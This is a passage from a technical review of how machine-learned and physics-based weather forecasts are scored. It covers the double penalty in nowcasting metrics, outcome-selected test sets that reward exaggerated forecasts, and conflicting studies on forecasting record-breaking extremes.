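None of the three 2026 papers reports a score for optical flow on SEVIR, although it had beaten most of the original networks there. Ling and colleagues did include PySteps, a standard optical-flow method, in a test on Swedish radar. For rain of at least 6.3 mm per hour, PySteps had a CSI of 0.049, higher than 11 of the 12 learned baselines, while their own model reached 0.136. For light rain, nine of the 12 learned baselines had a higher CSI than PySteps.

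Other evidence suggests that the movement of existing rain accounts for much of the skill on SEVIR. Nagashima and colleagues first trained a simple network to estimate how the rain moves, grows and decays, then used its forecast to guide their generative model. The simple network alone had a mean CSI of 0.355, higher than all ten baselines in their main comparison. They trained it partly on a smoothed version of the CSI, so some of that lead may come from the training objective.

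### MeteoNet, Shanghai, CIKM and HKO-7

Several other benchmarks use the same kind of task. They measure radar reflectivity in dBZ, a logarithmic scale of echo strength. Ling and colleagues equate 35 dBZ with about 6.3 mm of rain per hour.

MeteoNet comes from the French weather service, and the version in the 2026 papers has 1,310 test sequences, compared with 526 in the Shanghai benchmark. In both, a model receives 5 images and predicts 20. The highest threshold is 32 dBZ for MeteoNet and 40 dBZ for Shanghai, so a score for "the heaviest rain" includes much weaker echoes in the French data.

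CIKM comes from a 2017 forecasting contest. It has 4,000 test sequences, and in each one a model predicts only 10 images from 5. The original images are 101 pixels wide, and Ling and colleagues surround them with zeros to make them 128 pixels wide.

HKO-7 contains images from the Hong Kong Observatory, taken every six minutes on selected rainy days from 2009 to 2015. Its scoring gives more weight to errors in heavy rain. In one version of the test, a model can keep learning from new observations as they arrive, as an operational system could.

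Results on these benchmarks also vary between papers. In Nagashima and colleagues' table, AlphaPre has a higher mean CSI than DiffCast, a diffusion model, on both MeteoNet and CIKM. Ling and colleagues, using the same number of test sequences, found the opposite on both datasets. The differences may come from how each group trained or ran the two models. A small lead over a baseline in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, especially if the researchers copied the baseline's score from elsewhere.

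### The double penalty

A more basic problem is that a blurred forecast can get a better pixel-by-pixel score than a sharp one that misplaces the storm. Suppose a storm covers 100 pixels, and a model forecasts its size, shape and strength perfectly but puts it entirely in the wrong place. The forecast has no hits, 100 misses and 100 false alarms, so its CSI is 0. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the misplaced storm counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A second model forecasts a blurred storm of 300 pixels that includes all 100 pixels of the real one. It has 100 hits and 200 false alarms, for a CSI of 0.33.

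Which forecast is better may depend on the user. Someone deciding whether to close a road would get a useful warning from the smear, whereas the misplaced storm would falsely reassure them. But the smear gives little information about the storm's size or structure, and it would be a poor guide to how much water will fall in a river basin.

Squared error has the same problem in a stronger form. If the storm has an intensity of 1 in each pixel, the misplaced forecast has a total squared error of 200, while a forecast of no storm has an error of 100. Spreading the storm's rain evenly over the 300 pixels, at an intensity of one third, reduces the error to about 67. Training on squared error therefore favours the spread-out forecast.

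This faint smear gets a CSI of 0.33 only if one third of the storm's intensity is still above the threshold. Otherwise it counts as no storm. Blurring should therefore raise CSI at low thresholds and lower it at high ones, and Yu and colleagues' 60-minute results show this pattern. Earthformer, which produces smooth forecasts, had a higher CSI than their sharper model at the two lowest thresholds (0.767 against 0.763 at 16, and 0.691 against 0.681 at 74). The sharper model scored higher at the other four. Averaging CSI over all six thresholds hides this pattern.

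The false alarm ratio, the share of forecast storm pixels that are wrong, can be even more misleading for smooth models. At the threshold of 219 in the 100-minute test, four of the smooth models forecast only 1% to 5% of the observed storm area. For 10 to 14 of the 20 lead times, they forecast no storm pixels. Yu and colleagues count the ratio as zero in those cases, nominally a perfect value. They warn readers to consider the ratio together with the CSI and the share of the storm detected.

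### When forecasting too much rain pays

A model can also raise its CSI by forecasting heavy rain over too large an area. Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike any of three separate places. Forecasting it in only one place averages one hit for every two misses and two false alarms, so the CSI over many storms is 1/5 = 0.2. Forecasting it in all three places raises the CSI to 0.33, although this forecast contains no more information about the storm's location.

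This result depends on how researchers combine storms into one score. Yu and colleagues add up the hits, misses and false alarms over the whole test set before calculating the CSI for each threshold and lead time. If they instead averaged the CSI of each storm, picking one place would score 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.33, the same as the smear's. Adding up the counts also gives large storms more influence, while averaging over storms gives each storm equal weight, even if it covers only a few pixels.

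An equation derived by Yu and colleagues shows how far this incentive goes. For a model with a CSI of $\kappa$ at some threshold, a change that adds $\Delta M$ misses and $\Delta F$ false alarms improves the CSI exactly when

$$\Delta M+\kappa\,\Delta F<0.$$

Suppose a model forecasts heavy rain at one more pixel, where the true probability of heavy rain is $p$. On average, this turns $p$ misses into hits and adds $1-p$ false alarms, so it raises the model's CSI, $\kappa$, when $p>\kappa/(1+\kappa)$. A model with a CSI of 0.5 can therefore raise its score by forecasting heavy rain wherever the probability exceeds 33%. For a model with a CSI of 0.1, which is typical of the highest thresholds, the probability only has to exceed 9%. The incentive to forecast too much rain is therefore strongest for the rarest and most dangerous storms.

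To measure the effect, Ling and colleagues produced eight forecasts of each Swedish radar sequence and marked heavy rain wherever a minimum number of them predicted it.

| Forecasts that must agree | CSI | Forecast area divided by observed area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.176 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.12 |

The highest CSI came from the rule that predicted heavy rain over nearly twice the observed area. Ling and colleagues sensibly chose the second rule, which gave almost the same CSI and about the right area. A CSI is much easier to judge when a paper also reports the frequency bias, shown here in the last column.

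A single forecast had a CSI of 0.124 and predicted heavy rain over an area only 66% as large as the observed one. Some of the improvement from voting therefore came from forecasting more heavy rain rather than placing it better.

### Scores that allow for small displacements

Neighbourhood scores reduce the double penalty by asking whether the right amount of rain fell nearby. The most common is the fractions skill score, or FSS. For each neighbourhood, it compares the fraction of pixels above a threshold in the forecast, $P_f$, with the fraction in the observations, $P_o$:

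$$\mathrm{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum(P_f-P_o)^2}{\sum P_f^2+\sum P_o^2}.$$

The sums usually run over every position of a moving window, but a single square of 20 by 20 pixels is enough to show the idea. In this example, the square contains the storm, the misplaced forecast and the smear from the earlier example. The storm fills 100 of the 400 pixels, so $P_o$ is 0.25. The misplaced forecast has the same fraction and gets a perfect FSS of 1. The smear has a fraction of 0.75, which gives an FSS of 1 − 0.25/0.625 = 0.6. FSS therefore ranks the misplaced forecast above the smear, the reverse of their order by CSI.

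Pooled CSI is a simpler alternative. It replaces each block of pixels, often 4 or 16 pixels wide, with the block's highest value and then calculates the CSI as usual. In the example, both forecasts get a pooled CSI of 1 because each contains at least one storm pixel in the square. Pooling therefore doesn't penalize a storm misplaced within a block, or a smear that stays inside it. But because the blocks are fixed, a storm forecast just one pixel across a block's edge can still count as a miss and a false alarm.

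| Forecast | CSI | HSS | Frequency bias | FSS | Pooled CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect shape, misplaced | 0 | −0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smear covering the storm | 0.33 | 0.49 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| No storm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The HSS in the table is calculated for a map of 10,000 pixels. Like the CSI, it is subject to the double penalty, because both use the same pixel-by-pixel counts.

An FSS means little unless the paper states the threshold and neighbourhood size. With a large enough neighbourhood, almost any forecast with the right total rain area scores well. With a low threshold, the score mostly reflects broad areas of light rain. In Ling and colleagues' Swedish test, FlowCast had the best FSS (0.927) but a CSI of only 0.009 for heavy rain. Their own model had a slightly lower FSS (0.915) and a heavy-rain CSI 15 times as high. They conclude that smooth rain fields also tend to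 get a higher FSS.

FlowCast had the best CRPS in that test too. But Ling and colleagues merge their ensemble into one rain map before scoring it. For a single forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, which carries the full double penalty. Scoring the whole ensemble can avoid much of this problem. If its members place a storm in several plausible locations, each location gets a moderate probability, and every member can still contain a sharp storm.

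Yu and colleagues' results support this. On the 60-minute SEVIR test, the best smooth single-forecast model had a CRPS of 6.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, while FlowCast, scored with four members, had 4.9. The CRPS of a full ensemble is therefore a better guide than the CSI of one member to whether a nowcasting model has captured the uncertainty in a storm's path.

### SEEPS and rain forecasts for the coming days

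Forecasts for several days ahead have the same problem on a larger scale, because the position of a rain band becomes less certain with time. For daily rainfall, WeatherBench 2 uses a three-category score called SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space), which classifies each day as dry, light or heavy according to the local climate. Light rain is defined to be twice as common as heavy rain, so the boundary between them is very different in a desert and a rainforest.

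The penalties depend on how common each category is. If $p_1$ is the long-run share of dry days and $p_3$ the share of heavy ones, they work as follows:

- Forecasting dry when light rain falls costs $1/(2(1-p_1))$, and the opposite error costs $1/(2p_1)$.
- Forecasting light when heavy rain falls costs $1/(2p_3)$, and the opposite error costs $1/(2(1-p_3))$.
- Confusing dry with heavy costs the sum of the two penalties in that direction.

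For a place with 40% dry, 40% light and 20% heavy days, this gives the following penalties.

| Forecast | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| Light | 1.25 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Heavy | 1.88 | 0.63 | 0 |

A forecaster who gives the same category every day gets an average penalty of exactly 1, whichever category it is, so always forecasting drizzle scores no better than always forecasting dry weather. Suppose a rain band is equally likely to bring heavy rain to a place or miss it and leave it dry. Forecasting light rain, the compromise that a smooth model tends to produce, then has an expected penalty of 1.88, compared with 1.67 for dry and 0.94 for heavy. The compromise is the worst choice under SEEPS, although an amount in the middle is the best choice under squared error. This helps explain why HRES ranked first for rain in WeatherBench 2 by SEEPS,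 while the order of the models reversed by RMSE.

SEEPS treats all days of heavy precipitation alike, so a forecast of 15 mm can get a perfect score on a day with 150 mm. It also compares each place separately, so it still penalizes twice a sharp forecast that misplaces a storm, once where the forecast put the storm and once where the storm occurred.

The threshold-weighted CRPS addresses the first limit by counting only differences above a fixed amount. For a single forecast $f$, an outcome $o$ and a threshold $t$, it equals $|\max(f,t)-\max(o,t)|$. But it doesn't remove the double penalty by itself. Suppose the threshold is 20 mm, and 60 mm falls in one grid cell and none in the next. A high-resolution physics-based model forecasts the right amount in the wrong cell, and a smoother learned model forecasts 15 mm in both. The physics-based forecast has an error of 40 mm in each cell, or 80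 mm in total. The learned forecast has an error of 40 mm in the first cell and none in the second, so it scores better even though it didn't forecast heavy rain in either cell.

Taking the highest value across the two cells before scoring reverses the result. The observed maximum is 60 mm, which the physics-based model forecast exactly, while the learned model's maximum of 15 mm is 45 mm too low. Which comparison is fairer depends on the user. A flood forecaster responsible for both cells needs the comparison of maximums, but someone protecting a single town needs the cell-by-cell score.

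## What goes wrong when test cases are chosen because a storm occurred?

Heavy rain is rare, so researchers building a test set often pick cases in which they know a storm occurred. Many of SEVIR's events, for example, come from official reports of severe weather. Such a test covers dangerous weather, when forecasts matter most. But a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which cases will turn into storms, and a test that leaves out the cases in which no storm developed also leaves out many of the false alarms.

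*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. One of its examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, after which an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

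Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes in which two-thirds of the variance was unpredictable. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The ranking also reversed when their probability forecasts were scored with the CRPS.

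### The forecast that scores best

The size of the distortion follows from the selection rule. Suppose that, given the starting conditions $x$, the true probability of an outcome $y$ is $p(y|x)$. Whoever builds the test set keeps each case with a probability $w(y)$ that depends on what happened. For a forecast $F$ and a proper score $S$, where lower is better, the expected contribution of these cases to the total score is

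$$\int w(y)\,p(y|x)\,S(F,y)\,dy = Z(x)\int p^*(y|x)\,S(F,y)\,dy,$$

$$\text{where}\quad p^*(y|x)=\frac{w(y)\,p(y|x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\int w(y)\,p(y|x)\,dy.$$

$Z(x)$ is the share of cases with these starting conditions that enter the test, and it does not depend on the forecast. The integral on the right is the score that $F$ would get if outcomes followed $p^*$. A proper score is best when the forecast matches the distribution of the outcomes, so the forecast with the best score is $p^*$, which is proportional to $w(y)p(y|x)$. The true distribution $p$ scores worse than $p^*$ unless $w$ is constant.

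For example, suppose 100 days have the same starting conditions and a true rain chance of 30%, and it rains on 30 of them. A researcher keeps all 30 rainy days but only one in five of the dry days, which leaves 14 dry days. It rained on 68% of the 44 days in the test, so the best forecast for this test is 68%.

| Forecast every day | Brier score, all 100 days | Brier score, 44 selected days |
|---|---|---|
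| 30% (true chance) | 0.210 | 0.363 |
| 68% | 0.356 | 0.217 |

Selecting cases by their starting conditions does not cause this problem. If the researcher kept every day on which a front was approaching, $w$ would be the same for rainy and dry outcomes from the same start, so it would cancel out of the formula and the 30% forecast would score best.

### How much of an extreme a perfect forecast shows

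Selection by outcome also makes good single forecasts look too cautious. Suppose a temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part with variance $s^2$ and an independent, unpredictable part with variance $u^2$, both normally distributed. A forecast of the conditional mean then equals the predictable part. Among all the days with an observed departure of $y$, this forecast averages

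$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+u^2}\,y.$$

If the two variances are equal, a perfect conditional-mean forecast predicts, on average, half of the observed anomaly, so on days that turned out 10 °C warmer than normal, it averages 5 °C above normal. A researcher who looked only at those days might conclude that the model underestimates heat and double all its forecast departures from normal. That would double the mean squared error over all days, from $u^2$ to $s^2+u^2$, and make the forecast no better than climatology.

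The shortfall shrinks as the weather becomes more predictable. If 90% of the variance is predictable, the forecast shows 90% of the anomaly. The shortfall is therefore usually small for tomorrow's temperature and large for a single thunderstorm or a forecast ten days ahead. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist lost even on extreme outcomes when the predictable part was large enough.

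Grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this false appearance of bias. If the forecasts are unbiased, days when the model forecast 5 °C above normal should average 5 °C above normal. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends this check and illustrates it with supermarket sales. Every product that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because expected sales are always above zero, but that doesn't show that the forecasts were biased. Similarly, forecasts that fall short of record temperatures don't by themselves prove that a model is faulty.

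### DGMR's sampling and its two calibration plots

*How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) surveys nowcasting studies and finds that storm-rich datasets are common. The developers of DGMR and NowcastNet selected cases by the observed rain, and every study that uses SEVIR inherits that dataset's selection of cases. Few of the surveyed studies checked calibration, meaning whether events forecast with a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. Rank histograms are a common calibration check for ensembles, and every one that the surveyed studies published came from a storm-rich test set. The survey isn't exhaustive, but it includes some of the field's most influential models.

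DGMR's developers had a good reason to favour rain. In the British radar archive, about 89% of pixels are dry and fewer than 0.4% have more than 4 mm per hour. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, cut the archive into smaller squares and kept each sequence of images with probability

$$q=\min\left\{1,\;q_{\min}+\frac{m}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1-e^{-x_c/s}\right)\right\},$$

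where $x_c$ is the rain rate at one of the sequence's $C$ pixel values, $s$ limits the influence of very heavy rain, and $m$ controls how strongly the rule favours rain. A dry sequence enters with probability $q_{\min}$. In the training set, a sequence with 1 mm per hour over a tenth of its pixels was about 33 times as likely to enter as a dry one. For the 2019 test set, they used settings that favoured rain more strongly, so the same sequence was about 480 times as likely to enter as a dry one. This raised the share of pixels above 4 mm per hour from 0.4% to 1.5%.

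Ravuri and colleagues knew that this would bias the scores, so they weighted each test sequence by $1/q$. The weighted CSI matched the value from the full radar images. They also used the weights in a reliability diagram, which compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. But their software could not apply weights to the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls below all the ensemble members, between the lowest two, and so on.

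A perfectly calibrated ensemble may not produce a flat rank histogram if the choice of test cases depends on the outcome. Suppose a calibrated ensemble gives the same forecast every day, so the observed rain exceeds its median half the time. If the test keeps every day when the rain exceeds the median and one in five of the others, the rain exceeds the median on 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the test days. The histogram then makes the calibrated ensemble look as if it forecasts too little rain.

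Metzl and colleagues point out that DGMR's two plots disagree in this way. The weighted reliability diagram indicates too much rain, while the unweighted rank histogram indicates too little. They consider this consistent with the theory but not proof of it, because the two plots measure different things and nobody had run a controlled comparison.

The disagreement matters because calibration plots guide corrections. The *Nature* version of *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021) added a post-processing step that makes the ensemble more varied and randomly rescales the radar input. It cited improvements in both plots as evidence that the step worked. The better reliability diagram is good evidence, but a flatter rank histogram from a storm-rich test set could also come from adding unneeded rain.

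The study in which meteorologists ranked DGMR's nowcasts similarly used 141 days from 2019 that the Met Office's chief meteorologist had picked because they had medium to heavy rain. The participants saw each forecast alongside the observed outcome. They criticised the optical-flow method for making the rain too intense, so they didn't simply prefer the wettest forecast. But the study can't show how often DGMR would forecast heavy rain on a day that stayed dry.

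### The same model with two opposite biases

Metzl and colleagues then ran the missing controlled comparison, using a diffusion model that estimates German radar images from satellite images for 0, 15 and 30 minutes ahead. They trained it once on storm-rich data and once on a uniform random sample, then tested both versions on two test sets, one storm-rich and one uniform. Each training set had 425,713 sequences from the months May to October in 2015–2018, and each test set had 122,644 from the same months in 2020.

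The storm-rich sets were selected with DGMR's formula, but counting only the rain in the images to be forecast. A dry sequence had a 0.4% chance of being included, while one with rain of 1 mm per hour over a tenth of its pixels had a 13% chance. The uniform test set represents the conditions a continuously running system would face.

The table gives the average results for 20-member ensembles. Metzl and colleagues convert 10, 30 and 38 dBZ to about 0.1, 2.6 and 9.6 mm of rain per hour. The mean-rank bias summarises the rank histogram and is negative when the ensemble forecasts too much rain and positive when it forecasts too little.

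| Measure | Storm-rich training, uniform test | Storm-rich training, storm-rich test | Uniform training, uniform test | Uniform training, storm-rich test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, 10 dBZ | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| Frequency bias, 30 dBZ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Frequency bias, 38 dBZ | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| CSI, 10 dBZ | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.171 | 0.299 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.627 | 3.911 | 0.661 | 4.318 |
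| Mean-rank bias | −0.065 | +0.260 | −0.045 | +0.295 |

The model trained on storm-rich data forecast light rain over an area 54% too large on the uniform test set, but seemed to forecast it over an area 31% too small on the storm-rich test set. A developer who saw only the storm-rich result would add rain to a model that already forecast too much light rain. Both test sets indicated too little moderate and heavy rain, but the storm-rich set greatly exaggerated the shortage.

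The reversal occurs because the storm-rich test set leaves out many false alarms. Sequences with a lot of observed rain are usually included, but sequences where the model forecasts rain and none falls are usually not. The two frequency biases at 30 dBZ imply that pixels where the model forecast such rain were, on average, only a third as likely to be included as pixels where the radar observed it.

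The model trained on uniform data showed the same reversal, so the test set must be responsible. Moving from the uniform to the storm-rich test set changed that model's mean-rank bias by 0.340 and the other model's by 0.325. The reversal also appeared when Metzl and colleagues tested the storm-rich version over Italy, where neither model had trained.

The effect may be smaller for models that start from radar images. Satellite images show cloud tops and only indirectly show where rain is falling, which left much of the outcome unpredictable for this model. At 30 dBZ, its CSI was only 0.036 on the uniform test set. A radar-based forecast for the next five minutes is much more certain, so selecting cases by the outcome is almost the same as selecting them by the starting conditions. The two selections should differ more for forecasts an hour or two ahead, when storms have had time to form and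 decay.

### What storm-rich training changed

The derivation also applies to training. A generative model learns the distribution of outcomes in its training data, so an ideal model trained on the 44 selected days in the earlier example would forecast a 68% chance of rain. That forecast would also get the best score on a test set selected by the same rule, so the test can't reveal the bias that the training and test data share.

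The German model only partly followed this prediction. With storm-rich training, it forecast more rain at every threshold, but switching to uniform training removed only 30% of the excess in light rain, so the rest must have other causes. If the model had fully learned the storm-rich distribution, it would also have been calibrated on the storm-rich test set, but it appeared to forecast far too little rain there. Metzl and colleagues suggest that even storm-rich data may contain too few extremes for a model with limited training to learn their frequency.

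The model trained on storm-rich data also had clear advantages on the uniform test set. Its CSI was higher at all three thresholds, its threshold-weighted CRPS was 5% lower, and its shortage of moderate and heavy rain was smaller. These gains support the usual argument for oversampling, that a model needs enough examples of heavy rain to learn how it behaves. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

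The choice of test set also decided which version looked better calibrated. On both the uniform and the storm-rich test sets, the version trained on the same kind of data had a mean-rank bias closer to zero than the other version did.

### A setting tuned in the wrong direction

To see how this could mislead a developer, Metzl and colleagues ran the model trained on storm-rich data at three guidance scales. The guidance scale controls how strongly the input steers a diffusion model's output. At a scale of 1 the model runs as trained, and higher values exaggerate the satellite images' effect on the forecast.

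| Measure | Test set | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, 10 dBZ | Uniform | 1.54 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| | Storm-rich | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Frequency bias, 38 dBZ | Uniform | 0.69 | 2.14 | 6.47 |
| | Storm-rich | 0.23 | 0.71 | 2.25 |
| CSI, 10 dBZ | Uniform | 0.198 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| | Storm-rich | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.495 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Uniform | 0.627 | 0.674 | 0.916 |
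| | Storm-rich | 3.911 | 3.520 | 3.453 |
| Mean-rank bias | Uniform | −0.065 | −0.122 | −0.219 |
| | Storm-rich | +0.260 | +0.197 | +0.056 |

On the storm-rich test set, most scores are best at a scale of 4. On the uniform test set, the model at that scale forecasts the heaviest rain over more than six times the observed area, and its threshold-weighted CRPS is 46% worse than at a scale of 1. On the storm-rich set, only the frequency bias at 38 dBZ and the reliability diagrams at the higher thresholds show a problem with a scale of 4, and that frequency bias still makes a scale of 2 look better than 1.

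The CSI also contributes to the mistuning, because it can reward forecasting too much rain. At 10 dBZ it favours a scale of 4 even on the uniform test set, so a developer who tuned by CSI alone would choose too high a scale with either test set. The experiment tested only three values, so a setting slightly above 1 might be best for heavy rain, which the model forecasts too rarely at 1 and too often at 2.

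### The case for leaving out dry weather

Atureta, Jasin and Siegert (December 2025) released 1,000 radar sequences in *A curated UK rain radar data set*, which is small enough for training on a laptop. Each sequence covers a square 200 km wide for five hours, with an image every 15 minutes. They curated the set partly because many sequences in a uniform sample of that size would have been dry. They also argue that a test doesn't need to include clear weather, because forecasters would not usually run a nowcasting model then.

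The procedure draws a random time from 2011 to 2020 and a random place, then rejects the sequence if any data are missing or the total rain is below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is in the archive's units of 1/32 mm per hour, it corresponds to an average of about 0.1 mm per hour over the whole square and period.

At first, this rule concentrated the sample in the wetter north-west of the country, because sequences there passed the threshold more often. Atureta and colleagues corrected this geographic bias by dividing the area into 12 squares and drawing equal numbers of sequences from each. But the procedure has to reject more sequences to fill its quota in the drier south-east, so the ones it keeps there are less typical of the local weather.

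The argument about clear weather is reasonable, but it supports choosing cases by the rain already on the radar when the forecast starts. A forecaster can use that rain to decide whether to run a model, before knowing what will fall over the next few hours. In Atureta and colleagues' example, a network receives the first four images of a sequence and predicts the fifth, while the threshold counts the rain in all 20. A sequence in which early showers soon die out may therefore fail the threshold, although a model might wrongly keep the rain going in such a case. Applying a threshold to the first four images alone would leave out clear skies without using later rain. Atureta and colleagues published their sampling code, so anyone with access to the radar archive could make this change.

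### Weights, uniform samples and non-events

If the dataset's builders recorded each case's chance of being selected, $w(y)$, inverse probability weighting can undo the selection by counting each case $1/w(y)$ times in the score. In the earlier example, each rainy day counts once and each of the 14 dry days counts five times, which restores the original 30 rainy and 70 dry days. The 30% forecast again has a Brier score of 0.210 and beats the 68% forecast.

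In the German experiment, the weighted storm-rich test set gave a frequency bias of 1.540 for light rain, almost identical to the 1.541 from the uniform test set. Weighting can also correct for storm-rich training data. A model trained on such data with these weights had nearly the same calibration as the uniformly trained model. Ravuri and colleagues had also tried weights in training, but left them out because they found no significant advantage.

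Weighting requires every case to have had a known, nonzero chance of selection. SEVIR does not meet this condition, because the chance that a particular afternoon would produce an official hail report and then enter the archive is unknown, and many quiet afternoons had no chance at all. Weighting cannot restore those missing afternoons, or the sequences that fell below the threshold in the British dataset.

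Very small selection probabilities cause a milder problem. In DGMR's test set, the minimum probability was 0.00002, so a single dry sequence could count 50,000 times. A false storm forecast in that sequence could noticeably change the score.

A uniform test set needs no weights, but most of its cases are dry weather. The loss of precision may be small. For the model trained on storm-rich data, the 95% interval for the frequency bias at 38 dBZ was 0.58 to 0.86 from the uniform test set and 0.57 to 0.82 from the weighted storm-rich one. Both sets drew on the same six months of weather, so oversampling added more images of that summer's storms but no new storms.

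Adding non-events, cases in which a storm was possible but did not occur, partly fixes the problem in curated collections such as SEVIR. Extreme Weather Bench includes marginal events for a similar purpose. Non-events make it harder for a model to score well by always forecasting a storm, but the test still isn't fair unless their proportion is right or the score weights them correctly. The 44-day test already included 14 dry days, and the best forecast was still 68% instead of 30%.

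Researchers can also select cases by the forecasts, such as every day when a model predicted heavy rain. A comparison of two models should include each day when either model predicted heavy rain. Otherwise the test would include one model's false alarms and leave out the other's.

### Emphasising extremes without selecting them

The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps every case and puts the emphasis on extremes into the score itself. For a forecast that gives a probability $F(z)$ of at most $z$ mm of rain, and an outcome $y$, it is

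$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This is the ordinary CRPS with everything below the threshold $t$ left out. For an ensemble, the calculation is simple: raise every member and the observation to at least $t$, then compute the CRPS as usual.

Suppose the threshold is 50 mm, with a one-in-three chance of 80 mm of rain and a two-in-three chance of 20 mm. An honest forecast gives these probabilities, while an alarmist one always predicts 80 mm.

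| Forecast | Score if 80 mm falls | Score if 20 mm falls | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 13.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Always 80 mm | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Always 20 mm | 30 | 0 | 10 |

The alarmist forecast is perfect on the stormy days alone but comes last over all days, because the score then includes false alarms on days that stayed below the threshold. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the same method gave the perfect forecaster a much better score (0.018) than the extremist (0.575).

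Researchers need to fix the threshold before they see the results. If they try several and report the one at which their model does best, they overstate its skill. Setting a separate threshold for each case just below the observed value would be worse, because it would select events by their outcome again.

Threshold-weighted CRPS also doesn't correct the bias from selecting test cases by outcome. Metzl and colleagues used a threshold of 10 dBZ throughout, and on their storm-rich test set the score still favoured the guidance scale that produced far too much rain. It favoured the right scale only on the uniform test set or with inverse probability weights.

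Even with all cases included, a high threshold makes it hard to tell models apart. In the same simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, barely better than the 0.019 of a forecaster who always issued climatology, although their ordinary CRPS values were 0.46 and 0.57. Lerch and colleagues also found that when the threshold was far into the tail, the threshold-weighted CRPS identified the better of two forecast distributions much less often than an unweighted logarithmic score, which uses the whole distribution.

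## Why did studies of record-breaking weather reach opposite verdicts?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind better than three leading learned models. Three other groups tested forecasts of record-breaking weather in the same year and mostly found that learned models did better. All four studies used the WeatherBench 2 archive, and much of their disagreement comes from differences in test design.

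| Study | Forecasts compared | Test year | Truth in the main test | Cases in the main score | Better on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single forecasts | 2018 and 2020 | ERA5 for learned models, HRES-fc0 for HRES | Observed records | HRES |
| Biegert and colleagues | Single forecasts, recalibrated | 2020 | ERA5 | All | Mostly GraphCast and FuXi |
| Wessel and colleagues | Ensembles | 2022 | HRES-fc0 | All | Learned models (heat only) |
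| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Ensembles | 2022 | ERA5 | All | Learned models for heat and cold, mixed for wind |

### How HRES won on the records of 2020

Earlier studies of single events had produced inconsistent results. Zhang and colleagues noted that learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heat wave, so they built a test from every local record in a year.

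The thresholds for a record were the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, taken separately for each land cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month. Any more extreme value at 00 or 12 UTC in the test year counted as a record. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A heat wave that covers hundreds of cells for several days counts many times, so the number of independent events is far smaller. Records also need not be dangerous, since an unusually mild January afternoon can be a heat record.

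Over all land and dates in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had lower wind errors. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they had an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in their training data. They expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble, because these are trained on the same ERA5 data.

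In a press release from Zhang's university in Karlsruhe, KIT (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, who studies learned weather forecasts and was not involved in the study, as saying that the three learned models belonged to an "older generation".

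Because scoring only observed extremes rewards exaggeration, Zhang and colleagues added several checks. For each model, they compared the share of its forecast records that occurred with the share of observed records that it forecast. They scored HRES and GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. They also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using HRES-fc0 as the truth for every model. HRES performed best in all of these checks, which makes the evidence much stronger than RMSE on observed records alone would.

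However, operational GraphCast did worse than HRES even though its fine-tuning data included the records of 2020. A lack of similar values in training therefore can't be the whole reason for its errors.

### Underprediction without a cap

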